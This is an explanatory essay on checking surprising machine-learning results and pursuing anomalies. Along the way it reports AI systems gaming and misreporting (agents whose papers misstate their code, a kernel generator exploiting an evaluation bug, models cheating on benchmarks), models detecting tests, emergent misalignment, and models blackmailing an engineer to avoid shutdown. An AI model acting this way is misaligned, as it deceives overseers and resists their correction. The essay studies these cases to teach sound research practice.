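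When one of the agents repeated its papers on more powerful graphics processors, the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by their ability to design experiments. They also compared each paper with its code and logs, and found mismatches in 5% of one agent's papers, 31% of another's and 77% of the third's. A reviewer who read only the papers would have missed most of these mismatches. The agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, so these rates may be out of date.

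More recent models still make mistakes of this kind. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who had read ten of the empty answers would probably have raised the limit and started again.

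Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the grading criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

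It is odd for an agent to rely on its first attempts when it can repeat an experiment for a few dollars, but a researcher can partly correct this by asking for more rounds. The agent's preference for its own work is harder to fix, because she can't safely let it make the final choice among candidates it produced.

It is unclear how much of the choosing will be left to people. In a test based on political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In machine learning, a recent Claude model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on a set of tasks called TasteVal, but both the model and the experts were given the problem to work on.

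The leaf student could let an agent try 200 versions of her tint training overnight. Under the table's assumptions, if all 200 were equally good and she tested them on the same 300 photographs, the top scorer would look about 3.5 points better than it is, compared with 2.4 for the top scorer of 20. So she should keep the fourth farm's photographs where the agent can't open them, and test on them only once. She should also ask for a log of every run, including discarded ones, because she can't judge the winner without knowing how many attempts it was chosen from.

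She can't check all 200 herself, because at 20 minutes each that would take about 67 hours. She can check the winner, the baseline and a random handful of the others, rerun the winner with new seeds, and read the code that computes the score. If that takes a day, there is no point in having the agent run another night of experiments until she has finished.

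## Checking a surprising result for errors

Suppose the best method from the leaf student's overnight search raises false alarms on only 1% of the healthy leaves photographed in the evening at the fourth farm. Her previous best method, automatic colour correction, raised them on 8%. Her earlier results gave her no reason to expect such a large improvement, so she should check for a mistake before trying to explain it.

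### Why a surprising result is probably wrong

Say that 5% of ideas like hers really work this well, and that one that does produces a striking result 80% of the time. When an idea doesn't work, a bug or luck produces a striking result anyway 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such ideas, the 50 good ones give 40 striking results and the other 950 give 95. The chance that hers is real is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

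Now she runs a check that passes 95% of real effects and 20% of artifacts (results of errors or luck). Of the 1,000 ideas, 38 real effects and 19 artifacts would pass, so a pass raises the probability that her result is real from 30% to 67%. Passing a second, independent check raises it to 90%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the result is real by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so she needs more checks if the result was more surprising to begin with.

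| Share of such ideas that work | Real, before any check | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 28% | 65% | 90% |
| 5% | 30% | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 90% | 98% | over 99% |
| 60% | 92% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

The second check adds this much only if an artifact that passed the first is no more likely than any other artifact to pass the second. Running the same faulty code ten times counts as one check at most.

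A failed check cuts the 30% chance that the effect is real to under 3%. But real effects fail each check 5% of the time, so someone who ran six checks and gave up at the first failure would discard about a quarter of real effects. It's better to find out why the check failed.

All of these numbers are guesses, and the 10% affects the answer most. If her code were so well tested that errors and luck produced a striking result only 2% of the time, her result would be 68% likely to be real before any check. But an agent wrote this code overnight, so she should assume a rate higher than 2%.

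### Twyman's law and online experiments

Market researchers call this Twyman's law, which holds that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Ron Kohavi often invoked it while working on online experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) recalls, from memory rather than a count, that in "probably 9 out of 10" cases he and his colleagues found a problem that invalidated the result. With the error rates above, that figure would mean that only about 1.4% of the ideas behind those results really worked so well.

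Companies that run A/B tests, which show visitors one of two versions of a web page at random, can estimate the prior from how often their past ideas succeeded. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses such success rates to calculate what share of statistically significant improvements would be false. If tests had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the share would be about 6% at Microsoft, where a third of ideas succeeded, and 26% in Airbnb's search team, where 8% did. Airbnb's share would rise to 59% if its tests were so small that they detected only a fifth of real improvements. These figures include only false results due to chance, so bugs would raise them.

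A 2023 marketing paper reported a surprising result from a small sample of 919 visits, that rounding the corners of web buttons raised clicks by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to predict the effect before they had any results of their own. The median guess among 87 experienced people was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%. Three new experiments, each with about two million users or more, then found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

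When the Wikimedia Foundation rounded the corners of its donation box, it measured an effect of −15%. Its staff found this implausible and asked a statistician, who noticed that the two groups were the wrong sizes. A bug in assigning visitors or recording data had put between 50% and 100% of the data in one group, when it should have been half throughout. Testing more visitors wouldn't have corrected this error, unlike the one in the button study. Counting the examples in each group takes a minute, and the leaf student should do that first.

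### An order for the checks

| Check | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun with new seeds | A lucky training run | Any bug that is there every time |
| 2. Read the outputs | Blank images, a network that calls nearly every leaf healthy, a faulty grader | Errors that look normal in any single example |
| 3. Shuffle the labels | A good score that doesn't depend on learning what disease looks like | Clues that come with the real labels, such as a different camera for diseased leaves |
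| 4. Look for data leakage | Test photographs, near-copies or answers reaching the model | Leaks she doesn't think of |
| 5. Remove the supposed cause | A real gain with the wrong explanation | An error that affects only the version with the cause |
| 6. Reimplement independently | Bugs in her own code | Bad data, and misunderstandings that both programmers share |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. New seeds come first because the reruns take none of her time, and she can read outputs while they run. If she already suspects something specific, she should test that first.

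To shuffle the labels, she randomly labels each plant "healthy" or "diseased", uses that label for all of the plant's photographs, then trains and tests as before. The network should now flag leaves with either label equally often. If it still tells them apart, it must be getting the answers some other way, such as by recognising plants that are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling photograph by photograph wouldn't reveal this, because photographs of the same plant could get different labels.

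That is an example of data leakage, in which information from the test set, or from the answer itself, reaches the model during training or evaluation. A 2023 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected cases from more than a dozen fields using machine learning. In their case study of civil war prediction, complex models no longer outperformed much older statistical methods once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. They distinguish three main forms of leakage, and the leaf project could have all of them. Training and test photographs may overlap. The input may contain something that reveals the answer, such as a ruler that the agronomist placed only beside diseased leaves. Or the test set may not represent the conditions the claim covers, for instance if every evening photograph comes from one sunny week.

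She can look for overlap by finding the most similar training photograph for each test photograph and viewing the closest pairs. She can also try to predict disease from the camera model, file size and time alone. If that works, the network may be able to predict disease without using the leaf. She should also check the agent's log to confirm that the agent never opened the fourth farm's folder.

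For the fifth check, she trains the winning version again with the tint strength set to zero and everything else unchanged. If false alarms stay at 1%, the tint isn't the reason for the low rate, and the agent may have changed something else, such as the length of training.

A full reimplementation could take days, so she might start with the scoring program, the part most likely to matter. A friend could write a new one from a written description, without seeing hers, and run it on the saved predictions. Karpathy does something similar on a smaller scale in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, checking fast calculations against slow, explicit loops.

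### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a graphics processor. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested it on the 250 tasks of a benchmark called KernelBench. The system repeatedly wrote new kernels, checked that their output matched the standard PyTorch version, and used the fast ones as examples for the next round. Its kernels matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 tasks, and the median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times. For some operations, the kernels were at least 50 times as fast.

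Outsiders tried to confirm the speedups and failed. Four days after the announcement, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, describes how an exploit of this type works. The evaluation program runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in memory. The new kernel then does nothing. The program reads that leftover answer as the kernel's output and records the kernel as correct and extremely fast.

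Rerunning with new seeds wouldn't have caught this, because the PyTorch version leaves the right answer behind whatever the input. Reading the fastest kernels probably would have caught it, and the Stanford lab strongly recommends inspecting anything that scores highly. Another simple test is to submit a kernel that does nothing and see whether it passes.

The lab also compares kernel speeds with the hardware's limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping some of the work.

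Some huge speedups are genuine but unimpressive because the baseline is wasteful. One of the operations Sakana highlighted was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has only zeros off its diagonal. A baseline that does the full multiplication does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary, so a kernel can easily be 50 times as fast without any trick.

In a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x but fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50x to 120x. They also built a stricter benchmark, on which the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

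Every kernel in the original system's results had passed the system's correctness check. In the calculation above, artifacts passed a check 20% of the time. When a program generates thousands of candidates and keeps those that pass, the surviving artifacts are ones the check can't detect. Passing it again is no evidence that a kernel is real, so the final checks have to be ones the search never had access to.

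Stronger models have made this more pressing. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

In this case the researchers checked their own result and published what they found. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, normally with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with progressively worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that many academics used for such research. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

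| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss removes the supposed cause, since a coin toss contains no information about mathematics, but it still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Someone who had tested only a new reward and gained 20 points could easily have credited that reward. Shao and colleagues also confirmed that the model didn't change when no answer earned a reward. The mathematics of the method requires this result, so the check rules out some bugs in their code.

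They then repeated the experiment on other models. Spurious rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo families and sometimes made them worse, so part of the explanation had to lie in Qwen itself.

Shao and colleagues' own candidate explanation was the model's habit of writing out its reasoning as computer code without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers written this way rose to about 90% or higher. In a later version of the paper, they argue that the training algorithm is responsible. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and they show that this limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

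If accuracy with and without code reasoning stayed the same, a rise in code reasoning from 65% to 90% would lift overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 57.6%, only 8 points of the 21-point gain. Even a model that always reasoned in code would gain less than 12 points, so something else must have improved too.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed contamination as an explanation. Contamination is a form of leakage in which the test problems were in the model's original training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, even though the prompt left out the rest of the question. A Llama model completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On problems newer than the model, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

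They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is very strong, but the claim that this explains the gains is weaker. The fresh problems are not only newer than MATH-500 but also different in kind. They are long calculations with answers like 8586.00036544592, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with them. Any memorised answers were also in the model before the reward training, so contamination alone doesn't explain why random rewards would bring them out. Shao and colleagues had also tested on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. Correct rewards were clearly better there, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and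 4.5 points. That fits contamination, but the competition has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards can appear to help. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Chen and colleagues (2026), offers a theoretical model of how they could help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. On this account, random updates sometimes reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt has already brought out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. It finds, however, that the studies agree that a test older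 than the model can make any reward look useful.

While the dispute continues, anyone proposing a new reward can train with random rewards as a baseline, use at least two families of models, and test on problems written after the models were trained.

### Errors in results that nobody doubts

Karpathy's habit of predicting each result catches many bugs. The main objection to distrusting surprising results is that a wrong result goes unnoticed if it matches the prediction.

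Suppose 60% of the student's ordinary hypotheses are true, with the same error rates as before. Out of 1,000, she would get 480 real positive results and 40 false ones, so about 8% of her positive results would be wrong. That is much lower than the 70% for wild ideas, but researchers test far more plausible ideas than wild ones. If she tests 900 plausible ideas and 100 wild ones, she gets 36 false positives from the plausible ideas and about 10 from the wild ones. Running two checks on every surprising result would remove nearly all of the false positives from the wild ideas, but it would miss the 36 from the plausible ideas because those results wouldn't surprise her.

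The errors that remain also tend to favour what she already believes. Suppose one run in five has a bug, which is equally likely to raise or lower the score by five points. If she fixes none of the bugs, their effects cancel out. If she fixes every bug that lowers her method's score and none that raises it, the method will on average look half a point better than it is, even if she is never dishonest.

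Reinforcement learning papers may provide a real example. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took seven popular ones, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the scores reported for models before training with official figures and standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model does when tested properly, for example with the right answer format and recommended settings. A low score before training isn't surprising, which may be why the mistake was missed so often. Because of this mistake, some of the 21 points that the model in *Spurious Rewards* gained from random rewards could have come from learning the test's format.

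The remedy is to check some expected results just as hard. The easiest checks can run automatically on every experiment. Companies that run A/B tests commonly have software that compares the sizes of the two groups in each test, whatever the result. The student's training program could likewise check the number of photographs in each group, the starting loss and the score of a network given only blank images.

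For slower checks, the student needs a rule that doesn't depend on how she feels about the result. In a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team accepted results with p below 0.01 and repeated every experiment with p between 0.01 and 0.10. The student could roll a die before each experiment and, if it comes up six, run the full set of checks on the result. She should also check any result that several later experiments will depend on, however obvious it seems.

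She can also use random checks to estimate how often she is wrong. If 8% of her expected results are false and her checks catch every error, she has about an 80% chance of finding at least one false result in 20 checks. If she finds three or four, her error rate is probably higher than she assumed, and she should check the rest.

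## Deciding when an anomaly is worth pursuing

The leaf student's surprising result had a 30% chance of being real before she checked it, which is far too low to publish but may be high enough to justify a day's work. Deciding whether to pursue an anomaly, unlike deciding whether to believe it, also depends on how much work it would take and how much the result would matter if it held up. Three well-known findings began with something odd that the researchers could easily have ignored.

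### A model that called itself misaligned

In late 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether language models can describe habits they have picked up in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They expected the model to write insecure code and wanted to know whether it could tell. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and, when the team also asked about its alignment, rated that at 40.

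In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls being surprised because the original model had rated itself much higher. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. They then asked it about humans and AIs, and after some attempts got a clearly misaligned answer. In later tests of this question, the model's answers sometimes included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The team named this effect, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated questions, emergent misalignment.

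Betley wrote this account from memory, though soon after the paper came out. He doesn't know why he asked about alignment in an experiment about code, and he has forgotten the exact wording of the later question. The published wording gets a misaligned answer about 5% of the time, so ten attempts would have had about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by the head of the group, describes how they tested the duller explanations.

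| Dull explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning on code damages the model | Train on secure code instead | No misalignment |
| Insecure code does the damage, whatever the reason for writing it | Have the user ask for insecure code and give a reason | Almost no misalignment |
| The model has just stopped refusing harmful requests | Compare it with a model trained to accept them | Almost no misalignment in the comparison model, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests |

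The second control is the most informative, because it suggests that the effect depends on the bad intent that the training examples imply.

The size of the effect is less certain. The best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds, and those two models had more than 200 billion parameters. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. A researcher who followed the usual advice to try a small model first would probably have missed the effect.

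Other training data can produce a stronger effect. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets, 12 of which had a harmless version with the same prompts. It found that the harmless versions caused almost no misalignment, but it warns that reported rates depend on the questions, the AI judge and its thresholds, and that researchers still disagree about the cause.

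Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training that continues after the model has learned the task. In five of seven cases, they could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. But Evans reports a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models from very early in training. Both could be right, since Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as safe if the gap isn't statistically significant, and their test could easily miss a small gap.

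### A training run that nobody stopped

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 97, as hours do after 12. In their main example, a network saw half of all the division problems and was tested on the rest. It got nearly all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but for a long time it did little better than chance on the others. Normally a researcher would conclude that the network had memorised the answers, and would stop training it. After about 100,000 steps it began to improve on the unseen problems, and by about a million it answered nearly all of them correctly. The team called this delayed improvement grokking.

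The story of the discovery also appears to rest on recollection, and two accounts agree that it was an accident but differ in the details. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes a talk in which Alethea Power said the team "got lucky", because the person training a network went on vacation and forgot to stop it. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours.

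A lucky seed doesn't explain the result, since Power and colleagues repeated each experiment with at least three seeds. A network could answer many unseen addition problems just by learning that a + b = b + a, but this shortcut doesn't work for division. A leak of the answers is also unlikely, because it should have let the networks solve every operation they were tested on. For one more complicated operation, they never got beyond memorising, even with 95% of the problems in the training set.

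The delay also depended on the amount of training data. On one task, when the training set contained 25–30% of the problems, each percentage point removed raised the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%. At that rate, learning the rule would take five to eight times as long with 25% of the problems as with 30%. Weight decay also helped a lot, although the main example didn't use it.

A network that has really learned the rule should give the right answer even to training problems labeled with a wrong one. According to Quanta Magazine, a University of Maryland team trained a network on data with random errors and found that it did. Nanda analyzed the inner workings of a similar network and found that the general solution had been forming gradually before the test score jumped. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports a weaker form of grokking on images, film reviews and molecules.

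This doesn't justify letting every run continue. Power's networks were tiny, so forgetting to stop one used little compute. The leaf student's network trains in about three hours, and training it a thousand times as long would take about four months.

### Pictures that didn't seem to change

The third finding came from Christian Szegedy at Google. According to *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of notes on a lecture by Ian Goodfellow, Szegedy wanted to understand how an image network worked, so he repeatedly adjusted a picture of one object to make the network classify it as another. The network changed its answer, but the picture looked the same to a person. One would expect it to start looking like the second object. It seemed as if a bug had stopped the program from altering the picture, but the pixel values had changed.

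These notes are a second-hand account of the experiment, so the details may be wrong. In Scale AI's undated interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy recalls that he found these adversarial examples in 2011 but didn't publish them for almost two years because he was "too lazy". The paper they appeared in was meant to collect several curiosities, but other contributors dropped out. Other researchers published their own way of fooling neural networks in 2013, so he came close to losing credit for the discovery.

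Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, reports that pictures that fool one network also fool networks with other designs and other training data. This is evidence against one dull explanation, overfitting, because if each network had picked up random quirks from its training data, the same pictures shouldn't fool them all. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and averaging several models, also failed to fix the problem.

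He argues instead that the networks behave too much like linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Suppose an image has n pixel values, each with a weight of size m. Changing every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, adds

ε × m × n

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about ε × m × √n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change has about 388 times the effect of a random one.

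This explanation predicts that a single calculated step can fool a network, without Szegedy's gradual search, and the prediction was correct. In Goodfellow's example, a network was 60% confident that a picture showed a panda. After an invisible change, it was 99% confident that the picture showed a gibbon.

### What the cases share

All three effects also appeared in other models or tasks. Each changed when the researchers varied a suspected cause: the user's reason for wanting insecure code, the amount of training data, or the direction of the change to the pixels. Each also led to a prediction that could have failed.

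Most of this evidence came after the researchers had decided to continue. At first, Betley had only a strange self-rating and one bad answer, but a colleague suggested a follow-up test that took minutes.

A consistent error can pass the same three tests. If the agronomist had placed a ruler beside every diseased leaf, the student would get the high score with every seed, and it would fall when she cropped out the ruler. She could also correctly predict that the network would call a healthy leaf diseased if a ruler lay next to it. She would then fully understand the anomaly without having learned anything about rust.

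Researchers can also reproduce a finding many times and still disagree about whether it is an anomaly. In 2018, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as some models grew, their errors fell, rose and then fell again, contrary to textbook statistics. Others saw the same pattern elsewhere. According to MIT Technology Review, Alicia Curth and colleagues later argued that this "double descent" arises from measuring a model's complexity by its number of parameters. With a better measure, they say, the classical theory may hold.

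### A procedure for anomalies

1. Log every anomaly when it appears. Write down what you expected, what you saw, how to reproduce it and how likely you think it is to be real. Save the model and the exact prompt or data.
2. Set a small budget for ruling out errors before you start, such as ten minutes for most anomalies and a day for a few. If the behaviour comes and goes, spend some of the budget on repeats.
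3. Estimate what the result would be worth if it were real, in days of your ordinary work. Ask which belief it would change, and who would act differently.
4. Pursue it if the expected value exceeds the cost. Park it if it is promising but too expensive now, with a note of what would make you reopen it, such as a new model or a second sighting. Otherwise drop it, but keep the log entry.

The initial check of an anomaly needs a firm time limit. Someone who notices two anomalies a week and spends a day checking each has used 40% of her working week before pursuing either.

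### An example with numbers

Suppose the student's network flags 40 leaves for rust that the agronomist had called healthy. Two weeks later the agronomist rechecks the leaves, and 12 of the 40 (30%) now have rust. Of 400 leaves that both had called healthy, only 32 (8%) do. She expected no difference. The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the network can detect rust before people can see it.

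There are at least two more ordinary explanations. The agronomist may have missed faint rust the first time, or the flagged leaves may have been near infected plants and the network recognised that part of the field. She can check both in a day by asking a second agronomist to judge the original photographs without knowing which ones the network flagged, and by comparing each flagged leaf with an unflagged neighbour.

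She guesses that early detection has a probability p = 10% of being real, and that it would then be worth V = 100 days of her ordinary work. A proper study would cost C = 15 more days. The one-day check (c = 1) would pass a real effect with probability s = 90% and an artifact with probability f = 20%. If she does the study only after a pass, her expected gain in days is

psV − [ps + (1 − p)f]C − c = 9 − 4.05 − 1 ≈ 4

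Going straight to the study would lose her 5 days on average (0.1 × 100 − 15). The answer depends heavily on p:

| Chance that it is real | Chance after a pass | Expected gain from checking, in days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | −1 | Drop |
| 5% | 19% | about 0 | Park |
| 10% | 33% | 4 | Check now |
| 20% | 53% | 12 | Check now |

At 2%, a pass would raise the probability to only 8%. The study would then be worth 8 days on average, less than the 15 it would take, so the check couldn't change her decision and she would lose the day. The value matters as much as the probability. If early detection were worth only 50 days, she would lose about half a day on average by checking at 10%, so she should set the anomaly aside for now.

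Suppose she does the check, and the second agronomist finds faint rust in the original photographs of 9 of the 12 leaves. A careful person could see the rust in those photographs, so she drops the idea of early detection. But 9 of the 40 predictions she had counted as false alarms were correct, so she has been overstating the network's false-alarm rate and should correct the labels.

The first check of an anomaly in a language model often takes almost no effort. Betley could ask the model another question in seconds, so even a small chance of a real effect justified asking.

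### The anomalies nobody hears about

These published stories can't show whether researchers follow too many anomalies or too few. People seldom write about an odd result that took three weeks to investigate and turned out to be a bug, so the stories could make following anomalies look much more rewarding than it is. But people also don't write about real effects that they dismissed. Szegedy's discovery was nearly one of these, and Betley lists several points at which his team could have missed theirs.

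To find out, many researchers would have to log anomalies before investigating them, define success in advance (for example, another group reproduces the effect and finds it useful), and record the hours spent. Someone would then need to investigate a random sample of the anomalies they dropped. Suppose a group logs 1,000 anomalies, pursues 100 and finds that 5 are real and important. Its hit rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. If 1% of the 900 it dropped were real and important, it missed 9, more than it found.

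Nobody seems to have published such a count for machine learning. Kohavi's estimate that nine in ten surprising results were flawed covers only errors in online experiments, so it doesn't show how many of the rest were worth the time.

The student can at least test her own guesses. If she logs 50 anomalies that she thinks are each 10% likely to be real, and checks them all, about five should hold up. If none does, her estimates are almost certainly too high, because the chance of finding none would be only 0.5% if they were right.

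## Using the advice in alignment research, where metrics are weak

The leaf student can find out whether her network was right by going back to the field two weeks later. Alignment researchers can seldom check their results this way. They want AI systems to behave as people intend, including when the systems are more capable than today's and nobody is checking them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that researchers can't safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. For example, they might count how often a model lies in invented scenarios, then judge what the count implies about real ones.

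Three of the usual rules depend on a trustworthy metric. Beating a baseline is an improvement only if a higher score means better behaviour. Adjusting a method until its score rises produces whatever behaviour scores well, even if researchers wanted something else. Measuring a ceiling on performance requires knowing the right answers.

Other rules don't need a score. A researcher can read what the model wrote, ask which part of the plan is most likely to fail, and write down other explanations for a result. These rules can also mislead, because a transcript of good behaviour looks much the same whether the model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test.

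### How safety scores go wrong

A proxy can improve while the target gets worse. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another write-up of the half-hour training runs, describes AI agents looking for ways to make a small model refuse harmful requests. One team of agents optimized only the StrongREJECT benchmark. Some of its methods failed a separate check because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Those methods closed 95.2% of the gap between the untrained model's benchmark score and a perfect score, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed the check. In the worst case across these experiments, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

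A safety score can also rise just because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, which was used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. That score explained 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests, so a typical ability test would correlate with it at about √0.708 ≈ 0.84. MT-Bench was therefore nearly as much a test of ability as the ability tests were. A developer could have raised a model's MT-Bench score by making the model larger and called the result safety progress.

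A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents. But a new safety method has to make a model score better than other models of similar ability.

More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because they measure different aspects of it. The accuracy ranking on BBQ, a well-known bias test, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

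Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

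With π = 0.527, that comes to 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model in the comparison, ranked as the safest model there. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks.

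Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one such case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, so they could try the evaluations again. Subtracting a random change of the same size in a separate run would be a useful control, since any disturbance might alter the model's behaviour.

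As with checks on a surprising result, extra tests help less if the same flaw affects them all. Suppose 10% of models like this one are badly misaligned, and each of three tests passes 10% of the misaligned models and all of the good ones. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being misaligned. But if half of the misaligned models that pass each test do so because they recognize tests, and so pass all three, the chance is about 1 in 180, fifty times as high. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who misjudge such correlations could reach a badly wrong conclusion from studies that are each correct.

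### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to do this. The researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data couldn't have included them.

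They first asked why the model misbehaved. Training might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, other training might have had side effects, or safety training might have left a gap. They now favour the last explanation, because the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without the tools an agent uses. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about some other AI.

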